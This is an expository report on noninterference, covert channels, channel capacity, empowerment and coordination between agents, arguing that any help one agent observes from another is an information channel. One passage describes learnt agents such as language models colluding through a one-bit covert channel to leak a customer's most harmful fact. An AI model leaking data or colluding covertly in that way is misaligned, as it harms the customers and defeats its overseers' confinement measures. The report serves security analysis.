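# Noninterference and cooperation between agents: when joint work requires an information channel

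## What noninterference says and what counts as a channel

Noninterference is a security property of systems that several parties share. Party A does not interfere with party B when nothing A does changes what B can observe. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed it as a way to state which information flows a system must prevent. Engineers have since proved versions of it for operating systems and microchips, with a computer checking each step of the proof, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) applies the idea to conversations of AI agents.

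An agent here is any party that acts on a system and observes it, such as a person, a program, or an AI model with tools. Agents mostly work together by noticing what the others have done, which is more or less what noninterference forbids. How much joint work is possible under noninterference depends on what exactly counts as a flow of information.

### The confinement problem

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a customer program that gives confidential data to a service program owned by someone else. The customer wants the computation done without the service's owner learning the data. A leak generally leaves no trace, whereas bad work produces wrong outputs that the customer can use as evidence.

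The service could leak a customer's data to the service's owner in obvious ways, such as storing it until the owner next calls, writing it to a file in the owner's directory, or sending the owner a message. Even if all of these are forbidden, the owner must still get a copy of the bill. If the service computes the bill, it can set an amount whose last digits encode part of the customer's data. Lampson thought that a restricted format for bills could cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

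Other leaks are much odder. Suppose the operating system prevents anyone from writing to a file while somebody else is reading it. The service can send one bit by either opening a file for reading or leaving it closed. The owner receives the bit by trying to open the same file for writing, which fails if the service has it open. With two more files serving as clocks, the pair can send a steady stream of bits, although the service has only opened files it had permission to read. The service can also vary how heavily it uses the disk, while the owner runs a program that measures changes in the whole machine's speed.

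Lampson called a path like the disk load, which nobody intended for carrying information, a covert channel. The bill is a legitimate channel put to a second use. In this report, "channel" without a qualifier means any way one agent's choices can change what another observes, whether or not anyone built it for messages.

Lampson proposed that the customer, rather than the service, set the amount of the bill, though the service may refuse the job. The same rule covers the disk. The customer specifies how much load the service will appear to generate, and the operating system produces that apparent load, slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk reads if needed. This can waste a lot of computing resources, so Lampson also offered a less wasteful option for customers who can tolerate some leakage, which is to limit the rate at which covert channels can carry information.

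All this depends on a complete list of channels, which is a weakness because Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Rules about who may read and write which files don't supply the list either. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, by Ryan, gives the example of a user with low clearance who asks to create a file and is refused because a secret file of that name already exists. The refusal enforces the access rules but also reveals something about the secret files.

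### The definition

Goguen and Meseguer defined the absence of any path by its effect instead of listing paths. There is no path from one agent to another if deleting the first agent's actions from the history would make no difference that the second could detect. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restated this definition in a notation that is easier to work with and needs only a few symbols.

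The system is a state machine that starts in state s₀, and agents perform actions on it. The letters s and t stand for states, a for an action, u and v for agents, and α for a history, which is any finite sequence of actions.

- step(s, a) is the state the machine moves to when action a happens in state s.
- output(s, a) is what comes back to the agent who performs a in state s.
- run(s, α) is the state the machine reaches from s after the whole history α.
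- dom(a) is the agent who performs a. (Rushby's term is "domain", and a domain can hold several agents. One each will do here.)
- u ⇝ v means that u may interfere with v. The full list of such pairs is the flow policy. Every agent may interfere with itself, and the policy forbids any pair it does not list.
- purge(α, v) is what remains of α after deleting every action by an agent who may not interfere with v.

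A system is secure for a policy when, for every history α and every action a,

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a)

The left side is the output an agent gets from action a after everything that actually happened. The right side is the output it would have got if the actions the policy hides from it had never happened. Rushby describes a as an experiment the agent performs to try to work out what the others have done. In a secure system, no such experiment lets the agent detect a hidden action.

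Noninterference is a very strong demand. Goguen and Meseguer illustrate this with a file that does not exist at the start. If the commands for creating, writing, changing and deleting it may not interfere with some user, that user must always get the answer "no such file", whatever anyone else has done. The demand is also one-way, so forbidding A to interfere with B leaves B free to interfere with A.

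Noninterference is a claim about pairs of runs, so no single log can establish a breach. If a log shows A acting and B then reading a zero, there is no breach if B would have read a zero anyway. Ryan makes the general point that noninterference constrains the whole set of a system's behaviours and that nobody can test it one behaviour at a time.

### A shared counter

Let agents A and B share a counter that starts at 0. A has one action, *inc*, which adds one to the counter and returns "ok". B has one action, *read*, which changes nothing and returns the counter's value. The policy allows B ⇝ A but not A ⇝ B, so A must not interfere with B.

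If A performs *inc* three times and B then reads the counter, the output is 3. The equation requires the same output after the history is purged for B. Purging removes all three actions, because A may not interfere with B, so the counter stands at 0 and B's *read* returns 0. The outputs differ, and one such history is enough to show that the system is not secure.

If we change the machine so that *read* always returns "denied", the system is secure. B gets "denied" after three increments, after none, and after any other history. A's outputs don't vary either, because *inc* always returns "ok". A still changes the machine's state as much as before, but noninterference allows this as long as the change never affects B's outputs.

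Noninterference fails again if *read* still returns "denied" but B can also call *inc* and the counter is capped at 3. Calling *inc* on a full counter returns "full" and does nothing. B's *inc* therefore returns "full" after A's three increments but "ok" after the purged history, so B can find out that A has been active without being able to read the counter. As with Lampson's file lock, the channel is an error message that depends on who has been using a limited resource.

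### Why checking single steps is enough

The definition covers every possible history, and there are infinitely many, so they can't be checked one by one. *Unwinding and Inference Control* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1984) gives a theorem that replaces histories with single steps. Rushby's version first sorts the machine's states, separately for each agent u, into groups of states that look the same to u. The notation s ~ᵤ t means that s and t are in the same group. The system is secure if some sorting meets three conditions.

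1. Output consistency: if s ~ᵤ t and u performs a, then output(s, a) = output(t, a). States that supposedly look alike to u really do give u the same answers.
2. Step consistency: if s ~ᵤ t, then step(s, a) ~ᵤ step(t, a) for every action a. The same action never turns two lookalike states into states u can tell apart.
3. Local respect for the policy: if dom(a) may not interfere with u, then s ~ᵤ step(s, a). A forbidden action leaves the machine looking, to u, just as it did before.

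An induction comparing two copies of the machine shows why this suffices. One copy runs the full history and the other runs the history purged for u. They start in the same state, so they look alike to u. If the purge keeps the next action, both copies perform it, and by step consistency they still look alike. If the purge deletes it, only one copy performs it, and by local respect u can't see the change. The copies therefore look alike to u after any number of actions. When u then performs an experiment, output consistency guarantees the same result from both, which is the definition of security. Young's *Proof of Non-Interference Unwinding Theorem* uses the same induction on the portion of the state that each agent can view.

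For the counter that B can't read, all the states can go in one group for B. B always gets "denied", and no action can move the machine out of that group, so all three conditions hold for B. For the capped counter, output consistency requires states 2 and 3 to be in different groups, since B's *inc* returns "ok" in state 2 and "full" in state 3. But A's *inc* takes the machine from 2 to 3, so local respect fails at the same step that leaks information to B.

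A failed check may only mean that the sorting was badly chosen, but if no sorting passes, the system leaks. Rushby proved this by showing that every secure system has a sorting that passes, which puts two states together when no later sequence of actions could make u's outputs differ. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) surveys machine-checked proofs in this tradition, including proofs for the seL4 operating system and the Infineon SLE66 chip.

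### Clearances, secrecy and integrity

The definition lets a policy list any pairs, but in practice it only makes good sense for transitive policies, where u ⇝ v and v ⇝ w together imply u ⇝ w. Suppose a policy lists A ⇝ B and B ⇝ C but omits A ⇝ C, with the intention that B will vet whatever passes from A to C. The purge for C deletes all of A's actions, including those whose results B has vetted and passed on. If C can notice any difference between runs with and without those actions, the system violates the policy. The only way to satisfy such a policy is to split B into two halves that share nothing, but then B can no longer pass anything from A to C, so policies with a trusted intermediary need a weaker property.

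Transitive policies are exactly the multilevel policies of military security, in which every agent has a clearance and information may flow only to agents with an equal or higher one. Multilevel policies are transitive because "equal or higher" is a transitive relation. To show that every transitive policy is multilevel, Rushby puts agents who may interfere with each other in one class and treats each class as a clearance level. One class ranks below another when its members may interfere with the other's. Two different classes can't each rank below the other, because their members could then interfere with each other and would belong to the same class. Some classes may have no ranking relative to each other, as in Ryan's example of NATO Secret and UK Secret, where clearance for one gives no access to the other.

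If the levels represent degrees of secrecy, noninterference protects secrets by requiring that deleting everything the secret agent did would change nothing the public agent sees. Barthe shows that integrity, the protection of good data from bad influence, is the same definition with different labels. Trusted agents may influence untrusted ones but not the reverse, so deleting everything an untrusted agent did changes nothing for a trusted one. Goguen and Meseguer's 1982 policy for a security officer is an example. It consists of a single assertion, that nobody except the officer can affect what any user sees by using the commands that change permissions.

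The double reading matters for cooperation because a noninterference requirement that prevents a partner from corrupting an agent also blocks the partner's useful suggestions. The equation does not distinguish welcome influence from unwelcome influence.

### Counting the bits

Noninterference is a yes-or-no property, so a bill that leaks three bits a month violates it just as a full copy of the data would. Measuring how much information flows requires the theory in Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948).

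Let X be what A puts into a channel and Y what B gets out. The entropy H(X) is B's uncertainty about X beforehand, in bits: add up −p log₂ p over the possible values of X, where p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once B has seen Y. The difference is the mutual information,

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

which is how much B learns about X from Y. Shannon's example has a sender transmitting zeros and ones, equally often, over a line that garbles one in a hundred. Each symbol starts out as one bit of uncertainty. After reception 0.081 bits remain, so 0.919 bits get through, or 919 bits per second at a thousand symbols per second. One might have guessed 990, but the receiver doesn't know which ten symbols are wrong. A line that garbles half of them makes the point better. Half the symbols still arrive correct, by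 luck, and the mutual information is zero.

The capacity of a channel is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve. Shannon proved that suitable coding can carry information at any rate below capacity with an arbitrarily small chance of error, and that no coding can do this at a rate above capacity. That is why Lampson could say that the data would get out through the disk-load channel as long as the effect was not zero, although a slighter effect would make it take longer.

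If A can perform *inc* on the readable counter at most once between two readings, A can send one bit per reading. With up to three increments, there are four distinguishable totals, so A can send two bits. The capped counter gives at most one bit per attempt, since B's *inc* has only two possible answers.

Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, connected noninterference to information theory. If A does not interfere with B, and A's inputs are statistically independent of everyone else's, then the mutual information between A's inputs and B's outputs is zero. Millen showed that the converse is false, using a machine with two states, 0 and 1, that any agent can see and flip. A interferes with B, since one flip by A changes what B sees. But if a third agent, C, is equally likely to flip the state an odd or an even number of times, and B doesn't know which, then B is equally likely to see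 0 or 1 whatever A does. The mutual information between A's inputs and B's outputs is therefore zero even though A interferes with B.

Millen calculated the capacity as 1 − H(q), where q is the probability that the flips by everyone other than A total an even number, and H(q) is the entropy of a coin with that bias. If B knows the others' flips, A can send a full bit per observation. Otherwise, the capacity is about 0.53 bits at q = 0.9 and zero at q = 0.5. Noninterference does not depend on q and in effect assumes the worst case, that B knows or controls what C does. Millen calls this pessimistic, but it is sensible wherever B and C might be working together, because A can again send a full bit once C tells B how many times C flipped.

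Encryption also shows, on a larger scale, the difference between noninterference, which rules out any effect on what others observe, and capacity, which measures how much they could learn from that effect. Ryan notes that changing a secret message changes the ciphertext that everyone can see, so the sender interferes with the onlookers, but if the cipher is strong enough, they learn nothing about the message.

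Neither measures damage. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) revisits Lampson's scenario with a service and an owner that are both learnt agents, such as language models, and share plenty of common knowledge. If both can work out that the most harmful fact about a customer is whether she is likely to default on a loan, the service can use its one bit to reveal that fact. A limit on capacity still protects a customer when the harm is spread over a long record, but it may do very little when the harm depends on a single yes-or-no fact. The same reasoning should also help honest partners, who may need only one well-chosen bit to get a job done.

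### What the model leaves out

The equation does not account for time. Suppose "denied" arrives a millisecond later for every unit on the counter that B can't read. The equation still holds, because a delay is not an output, but anyone who times the reply can work out the counter's value. The usual fix is to count such traces as part of what the observer sees. Barthe describes a policy of this kind for cryptographic code, under which neither the branches a program takes nor the memory addresses it touches may depend on secrets. *Granite* (2026) extends proofs about timing from the digital logic of a processor up to its instruction set. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (2026) recounts that adding timing constraints can make a secure system insecure, and that no algorithm can decide every case of one general timed version of the property, though narrower versions are decidable.

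The 1982 machine is also deterministic, so the same history always gives the same output. If a machine makes random choices, the same history can give different outputs, and the equation no longer compares single values. Comparing the sets of possible outputs instead would miss some channels. Suppose B's *read* returns 1 nine times in ten when A has acted and one time in ten when A has not. Both outputs are possible either way, so the sets match, but A can still send B about half a bit per reading. A specification that leaves a choice open can also permit a channel. If it allows *read* to return "0 or 1", a programmer can satisfy it with code that returns A's secret bit.

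Researchers have proposed many ways to extend noninterference to nondeterministic systems but have not settled on one. In *Noninterference Security in Communicating Sequential Processes*, Noce (2025) says that any extension should rest on a precise mathematical theory of nondeterminism and should be no weaker than the original definition when applied to deterministic machines.

Goguen and Meseguer set aside the problem of users who infer forbidden facts by combining permitted ones. *Noninterference*, Purdue University's lecture notes on their paper, points out that the model assumes the starting state contains nothing sensitive, and that information enters only through commands and leaves only through outputs. The purge deletes actions but leaves the machine's initial contents unchanged, so two agents who both begin with the same list of random numbers can consult it as often as they like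 without interfering with each other.

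## A helper and a waiting agent: why observed help is a channel

The simplest joint task has a helper, A, and a waiting agent, B. A may put a file in a store, and B reads the store and continues with whatever is there. The store holds at most one file and starts empty. A's action *put* places the file in the store and returns "ok". B's action *fetch* returns the file and clears the store, or returns "empty" if there is no file. The policy forbids A to interfere with B but allows B to interfere with A.

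If A puts the file in and B then fetches, B gets the file. If we delete A's action from the history, B gets "empty". The outputs differ, so the system violates the policy.

### The proof and its premises

The general argument is no longer than the example. Take any two histories, α and β, that differ only in what A did. The purge for B deletes everything A did, so it turns both into the same history. In a secure system, then, any action b of B's must satisfy

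output(run(s₀, α), b) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, B)), b) = output(run(s₀, purge(β, B)), b) = output(run(s₀, β), b)

If B gets different outputs after α and β, one of these equalities is false and the system is not secure. This holds whether A does nothing in β or helps in some other way.

The argument involves hardly any mathematics. Noninterference means that B can detect no effect of A's actions, and help that B notices is an effect B can detect. So A can help B under noninterference only if B does not observe the outcome or A could not have done otherwise.

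### How much the help can carry

Suppose A can bring about n results that B can tell apart, and B knows what everyone else has done. If A picks each result with equal probability, B starts with log₂ n bits of uncertainty about A's choice and ends with none, so the mutual information is log₂ n bits. This is the maximum, because an output with n possible values can carry at most log₂ n bits. Lowe (2004) similarly defines the capacity of a covert channel by counting the behaviours of one user that another can distinguish.

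With a single fixed file, n is 2 and A can send one bit per fetch. If A can choose among eight files or leave the store empty, n is 9 and A can send about 3.2 bits. If A can write a file of 1,000 bytes, it can send about 8,000 bits. A designer can reduce the number of options, but as long as B can reliably tell help from no help, A can send at least one bit per use.

Noise can reduce the capacity below one bit per use without closing the channel. In *Covert channel detection using Information Theory*, Hélouët and Roumy (2011) describe a system in which a user picks one of three actions and an observer sees one of three results, each of which could have come from two of the actions. The observer can rule out one action but can't tell which of the other two the user took. The capacity is still about 0.58 bits per use.

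"Per use" assumes that A can use the channel again. If *fetch* left the file in the store, B would read "empty" until the file arrived and then get the file on every later reading. Over k readings, A could choose only when the change comes, if at all, so there would be k + 1 possible sequences. They carry log₂(k + 1) bits in total, or about 10 bits in a thousand readings, compared with a thousand bits for the store that clears itself. Mestel (2019) proved in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* that the flow in deterministic finite-state machines like Goguen and Meseguer's is always either logarithmic or linear. Hélouët and Roumy don't count interference that can happen only once as a covert channel, because it can't carry a message of arbitrary length, but noninterference still forbids it.

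The proof also requires the machine to be deterministic. If the machine behaves randomly, comparing sets of possible outputs can miss a channel. In an example from Hélouët and Roumy, this comparison misses a channel in which the sender's choice alone determines what the observer sees.

### Help that B never observes

Suppose A encrypts the files that B keeps in the store, and the store decrypts each file when B fetches it. A thief who steals the disk can no longer read the files. B is better off, but *fetch* returns the same files as before, so A has not interfered with B.

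This exception is narrower than it looks, because the definition covers everything B might do later. If the thief would have used the files to empty B's bank account, and the bank is part of the system, then B's balance depends on whether A encrypted the files. A therefore interferes with B, perhaps months later. Many benefits that go unnoticed at first are eventually noticed, so the exception doesn't cover them.

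A may instead help a third agent, C, by putting the file where only C can read it. A then interferes with C but not with B. A flow policy lists pairs of agents, and Millen treats outputs to other users as irrelevant to the flow between two users. Agents who never observe each other can therefore still contribute to the same job. But the effect of A's help must stop at C. If C starts work early because the file has arrived, and B can see C start, A has interfered with B through C.

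### Help that always comes

Suppose A puts the file in every night, and B fetches it every morning. B learns nothing about A's choices, because A's behaviour never varies. The entropy of A's input is zero, so the mutual information between A's input and B's output is also zero. Under the purge definition, A still interferes with B, because if a night's delivery were deleted, B would get "empty" the next morning.

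The definitions disagree because mutual information depends on how often A actually does each thing, while the purge equation covers every history the machine accepts. A does only one thing, so the mutual information is zero, but the purge equation still counts histories with a night off, even if A never takes one. Capacity agrees with the purge equation here because it is the maximum mutual information over all the ways A might behave, which is one bit per night however regular A has been. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) draws the same contrast, arguing that mutual information can't represent causation because it is the same in both directions, whereas capacity assumes complete control over the input and has a direction.

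Mutual information can also be positive where there is no influence. *Security Models and Information Flow* (McLean, 1990) describes a system that must record each new value in a secret audit file before the value may appear in a public file. The public file therefore matches what the audit file held a moment earlier, although the audit file has no effect on it. Hélouët and Roumy give a similar case with three agents, in which one agent's random choices dictate what the other two do. Each of those two can infer about a third of a bit per step about the other, but only the first agent has any choices to make, so only it could be sending information.

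McLean concluded that a security breach needs both a statistical and a causal dependency. By that standard the nightly delivery is harmless, because its dependency is only causal. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* (Halpern and O'Neill, 2018) counts one agent as keeping its secrets from another if the second can't rule out anything the first might have done. The delivery seems to pass this test too, because B has nothing to rule out when A has only one possible behaviour.

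The right measure depends on whether it is safe to assume that A will keep to its habits. Mutual information suits an auditor who knows A's program and wants to know how much B has learnt from it. The purge equation and capacity suit a designer who must allow for a bug or an intruder in A, because the whole channel already exists and A can send a signal by missing one night.

If A cannot miss a night, there is a good case for treating the delivery as part of the machine, like the ticking of a clock. The file then appears each morning without any action by A in the history, so the purge has nothing to delete. Purging handles such cases badly because it needs the machine to accept every action in every state, and deleting actions can produce a sequence of events that could never happen. Mardziel (2007) therefore replaced the purge with a comparison of runs: if an agent can't tell two sequences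 of actions apart, it must not be able to tell their outcomes apart either. If the helper cannot stay idle, there is no idle run to compare. However, treating the delivery as part of the machine means that it no longer counts as something A does for B.

### Help with a backup

Suppose the store keeps a backup, and a *fetch* that finds no file restores the file from the backup and returns it. B gets the file whether or not A has put it there. B's outputs are the same after any two histories that differ only in A's actions, so A does not interfere with B and the capacity is zero, but A's work also makes no difference to B.

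A's delivery may again have benefited a third party instead of B. If restoring files costs money, A has saved money for whoever runs the backup. B also stays unaware of whether A delivered only if the backup is a perfect substitute. B can infer that A did not deliver if the copy is a day old, or if it takes longer to arrive and B can time it.

The backup also has to be part of the machine. Suppose a fourth agent, D, supplies the file on the nights when A does not. The definition covers every history, including one in which neither of them acts, and B sees a difference between that history and one in which only A acts. D's record of supplying the file doesn't change this, for the same reason that A's didn't in the nightly delivery.

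Most real backups sometimes fail, so a helper is still worth having. Suppose the backup fails at random one time in a hundred. If A delivers, B always gets the file, and if A doesn't, B gets "empty" one time in a hundred. The capacity of this channel is about 0.005 bits per fetch, so A would need nearly two hundred fetches to send one bit. Making the backup more reliable reduces both the channel's capacity and the value of A's help to B, and both reach zero when the backup never fails.

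### Empowerment, a measure of possible influence

Researchers on robots and artificial life use a measure that has both premises built in. Klyubin and colleagues were looking for something an organism or robot could pursue in any situation, in place of goals tailored to one task. They noticed that sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person all bring more options. Their measure, empowerment, is the capacity of the channel from an agent's next n actions to the reading of its own sensors n steps later:

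empowerment = max I(next n actions; sensor reading after n steps)

where the maximum is over all probabilities the agent could give to its sequences of actions. The calculation treats the agent as free to choose any sequence, so it always could have done otherwise. It also counts only what the sensors register. A neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a certain neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives any result, directly or indirectly, this control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. Actions with the same effect on the sensors count as a single action, as *put* and staying idle do for a B with a perfect backup.

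Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, use a two-agent version of empowerment called transfer empowerment, which is the channel capacity from one agent's actions to the other's sensors. From A to B, this capacity is one bit while the store is empty. Once the file is in place, it drops to zero until B's next *fetch*, because putting the file in again changes nothing. Empowerment therefore has a value for each state of the machine, whereas noninterference holds or fails for the machine as a whole.

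If A does not interfere with B, transfer empowerment from A to B is zero in every reachable state. On a deterministic machine the converse also holds, provided the calculation treats the other agents' actions as known and includes doing nothing among A's options. Zero capacity then means that B's reading is the same whatever A does. If the calculation treats the other agents' actions as random noise, the converse fails, as it did for Millen's machine with the flipping third agent.

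Salge and Polani want robots to maximize the transfer empowerment from their human partners. A robot that does so stays where the human can affect it and reacts predictably to what the human does. A noninterference policy would instead require transfer empowerment to be zero. Both can be reasonable, since a warehouse robot should respond to the person beside it but a payroll system should not respond to a stranger.

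They also discuss robots that raise a human's empowerment. In one simulation, a laser blocks the human's way but doesn't harm the robot, so the robot does best by standing in the beam and letting the human past. This help is also a channel from the robot to the human, because a human who tries to walk past will find out whether the robot is in the beam, and so the robot's choice of where to stand reaches the human's senses. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes raising another agent's empowerment from gaining influence over that agent, but here the robot's help involves both.

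Shah and colleagues approximate the motion of a group by a matrix. The diagonal blocks give each agent's influence over its own future, and the off-diagonal blocks give its influence over the other agents' futures. In one experiment, a tendon connected two agents, each of which maximised only its own empowerment. They cooperated when their strengths were similar, but one dominated the other when their strengths were unequal. Noninterference in both directions would require the off-diagonal blocks to be zero, which would mean removing the tendon's effect.

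Like any capacity, empowerment describes what an agent could do. Salge and Polani give the example of an agent that prefers to stand where it could jump off a cliff, without ever jumping. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) adds that the probabilities that achieve the maximum serve only to score a state, and that the score is literally a rate of communication only over many uses. A high transfer empowerment from A to B is therefore no evidence that A is sending B messages.

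It also doesn't show that B uses what it sees. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) measures transfer empowerment to the other agent's next action instead of its sensors, to isolate influence on that agent's decisions. If B fetches the file and then acts exactly as it would have without the file, this version is zero even though the sensor version is one bit. If B's actions depend on A only through what B observes, the action version can't exceed the sensor version, so help that changes what B does must first change what B observes.

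### What has been proved

Suppose two histories of a deterministic machine differ only in A's actions, and one of B's actions returns a different output after each. The machine then violates every policy that forbids A to interfere with B. If A can choose among n such histories, each giving B a different output, and B knows what the other agents did, A can send B log₂ n bits. A can send the same number of bits again whenever the machine returns to a state that offers the same choice.

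Noninterference from A to B rules out useful cooperation only if "A usefully helps B" means that B at some point observes something it would not have observed had A acted differently, and that A could have acted differently. Under that definition, noninterference and useful help from A to B contradict each other, so no design can provide both. The proof does not cover benefits that B never observes, work for third parties, or deliveries attributed to the machine rather than to A.

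## Dividing tasks between agents: when no message is needed and when one is

Agents that never observe each other can still do a job together if a third party collects the results. *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2004) studies a large class of such jobs. Its main example is a team of rovers that explore neighbouring areas of Mars and can't communicate while they work. Each rover sees only its own position and data and the time left in the day, and a ground station later scores everything the team has collected. Military drones on reconnaissance face a similar restriction, because a radio message would reveal their location to the enemy.

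The score can be lower or higher than the sum of what each rover earns separately. Two rovers that run the same experiment on the boundary between their areas waste some effort. Two different pictures of the same place, however, may be worth more together than apart. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) gives the example of two rovers photographing a canyon from opposite sides, which may allow a better 3D reconstruction.

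### Rovers that share only a score

The model is a decentralised Markov decision process, in which several agents act and each may see only part of the system's state. The system moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend on its current state and the agents' actions. Becker and colleagues split the state into a part sᵢ for each agent i and a part s₀ for things like weather and time, which affect the agents but no agent can change. They then impose two conditions.

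- Transition independence: the next value of sᵢ depends only on its current value, on agent i's own action, and on s₀. The next value of s₀ depends only on its current value.
- Observation independence: what agent i observes depends only on sᵢ, s₀ and agent i's own action.

If one rover could leave a marker on a rock, for instance, the others would have to be unable to detect it.

These conditions imply noninterference in both directions, with probabilities in place of single outputs. If two runs with rovers A and B differ only in what A does, the weather has the same probability distribution in both runs. B's part of the state depends only on the weather and B's own actions, so its distribution is also the same in both runs, and so is the distribution of B's observations.

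The agents' only connection is the score. Each agent earns points for its own work, and the system adds a bonus or penalty c whenever A and B both do their part of some shared task. The expected score is

V(A's plan) + V(B's plan) + the sum over shared tasks of c × P(A does its part) × P(B does its part)

where V is what a plan earns on its own.

In one of Becker and colleagues' examples, two rovers, A and B, can both reach a boundary site worth 9 points, where a second visit adds nothing. A's best alternative is worth 6 points and B's is worth 8. Suppose each rover has time for only one site. If each maximises its own points, both go to the boundary site and the total score is 9. If they plan together beforehand, A goes to the boundary site, B goes to its alternative, and the total is 17. The plan does not break noninterference, because both rovers have it before the run starts.

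A plan agreed in advance doesn't let B respond to something that only A learns after the two have parted. Suppose A breaks down before reaching any site on half of all days. The best plan stays the same, but it now scores 12.5 on average, with 8 points from B every day and 9 from A on the days it doesn't break down. If B could learn of a breakdown in time, it would go to the boundary site on those days, and the average would rise to 13.

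Noninterference also lasts only while the rovers are out of contact with the ground station. They periodically send it their data and receive new missions, and if B's new mission depends on what A found, A has interfered with B through the station. The score must also stay hidden from the rovers. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) considers robots that move independently but whose rewards can depend on the positions and actions of the whole group. If a robot sees this reward after every move, the reward is a channel from the other robots.

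Planning is easier when no information passes between the agents. Finding the best joint plan is generally NEXP-complete even for two agents, so no algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time. Becker and colleagues adapted a theorem from Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, to show that the problem is only NP-complete if the two independence conditions hold and each agent fully sees its own part of the state. Nobody knows whether NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time.

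The difference comes from the size of a plan. In the general problem, an agent may be able to use an old observation to infer what the other agents are doing, so its plan has to specify an action for every possible sequence of observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run. A rover can't infer anything about the other rover's actions from its own observations, so its plan needs only one action for each state it could be in. A only needs to know how likely B's plan makes it that B will do its part of each shared task. Becker and colleagues' algorithm finds every plan for A that would be best for some set of these probabilities, works out B's best reply to each, and keeps the best pair. If there are no bonuses or penalties, the problem splits into separate single-agent problems that can be solved in polynomial time, and the agents gain nothing by planning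 together.

### Random choices agreed in advance

A fixed plan is predictable, which is a problem if an opponent is watching. Agents can instead agree to act at random in a coordinated way. In *Coordination Capacity*, Cuff, Permuter and Cover (2009) showed that this takes no communication if the agents choose all the actions themselves.

Suppose that each day A and B must do different tasks, chosen at random from k tasks. Before they part, they each take a copy of the same list of random numbers and agree which pair of different tasks each number stands for. Each day they both look up the next number, and A does the first task of the pair and B the second. Random values that all agents hold in advance are called common randomness. The same method can produce any joint distribution of actions, for any number of agents, because they can assign the numbers to combinations of actions in any proportions.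 As with the rovers' plan, consulting the list is not interference.

Cuff and colleagues also calculated that, for three agents with a large number of tasks, this uses about 3 log₂ 3, or 4.75, bits of common randomness per round. The agents need common randomness only to assign each of them a random third of the tasks, and each can then pick privately from its own third. With 1,000 tasks, specifying all three choices would take about 30 bits.

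Agents need common randomness only if their actions have to look random. Cuff and colleagues distinguish empirical coordination, in which each combination of actions occurs with the right frequency over a long run, from strong coordination, in which a statistician could not tell the sequence of actions from a truly random one. A fixed timetable achieves empirical coordination, but strong coordination matters against an opponent who looks for patterns.

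### When somebody else chooses A's task

Now suppose someone outside the team assigns A's task at random and tells only A. B must still do a different task. The shared list is no longer enough, because it is independent of A's assignment.

Let X be A's task and Y be B's. Cuff and colleagues proved that A and B can achieve a given joint distribution of X and Y if and only if A can send B messages at a rate of at least I(X;Y) bits per round, where I(X;Y) is the mutual information between the two tasks. Without messages, they can only achieve distributions in which their tasks are independent.

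A lower rate fails because B chooses its actions using only A's messages and things that are independent of A's tasks, such as the shared list. Any information about A's tasks in B's actions must therefore come from the messages, so if the messages total m bits, B's actions can contain at most m bits of it. Over n rounds, the desired pattern requires n × I(X;Y) bits, so m must be at least that large.

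For task assignment, B's task is equally likely to be any of the k tasks if we don't know A's, and any of the other k − 1 if we do. The mutual information is therefore

I(X;Y) = log₂ k − log₂(k − 1) = log₂(k/(k − 1))

A and B can get close to this rate by sharing a numbered list of random timetables, each of which gives B a task for each of the next n rounds. A random timetable avoids A's task in any one round with probability (k − 1)/k, and in all n rounds with probability ((k − 1)/k)ⁿ, so a list somewhat longer than (k/(k − 1))ⁿ will almost certainly contain a timetable that never clashes. Once A knows its n tasks, it finds such a timetable and sends B the number, which takes about n log₂(k/(k − 1)) bits.

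| Number of tasks | Success rate with no message | Bits to name A's task | Bits to avoid it, one round at a time | Bits per round to avoid it, in long blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 67% | 1.585 | 1 | 0.585 |
| 10 | 90% | 3.322 | 1 | 0.152 |

If A picks one of k tasks at random and sends no message, B will pick the same task one time in k on average, whatever its strategy, so its success rate is 1 − 1/k. With ten tasks, a message of about 15 bits is enough to prevent every clash over a hundred rounds, whereas telling B which task A picked in each round would take about 332 bits.

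These savings require long blocks. *Zero Error Coordination* (Abroshan, Gohari and Jaggi, 2015) studies coordination that must never fail, including the case of a single round. In that case, B needs a set of actions that includes an acceptable one for every task A might have. Two tasks are enough for any k, since B can do task 1 unless A has it, and do task 2 if A does. One task is not enough, because A might have it, so a single round requires one bit regardless of k.

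Blocks of two rounds already help. With three tasks, the list can consist of "task 1 both times", "task 2 both times" and "task 3 both times". A's two assignments rule out at most two of these, so A can always name one that works. Choosing among three entries takes 1.585 bits, or 0.79 per round. For ever longer blocks, Abroshan and colleagues cite a formula that McEliece and Posner proved. Applied to this problem, it gives log₂(k/(k − 1)) again, so in the limit, avoiding every clash takes no more bits per round than avoiding nearly all of them. Blocks do cause delay, because A has to know its tasks for the whole block before B can start.

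A policy that forbids A to interfere with B rules out all of these schemes, however few bits they use. If the policy can't change, it is sometimes possible to change the job so that B needs no message. For example, if A is only ever assigned odd-numbered tasks, B can stick to the even-numbered ones. If the policy allows a limited flow, the formula gives the minimum the job requires, and an auditor can ask why A is sending more. However, the formula doesn't restrict what the bits mean.

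### Three agents in a line

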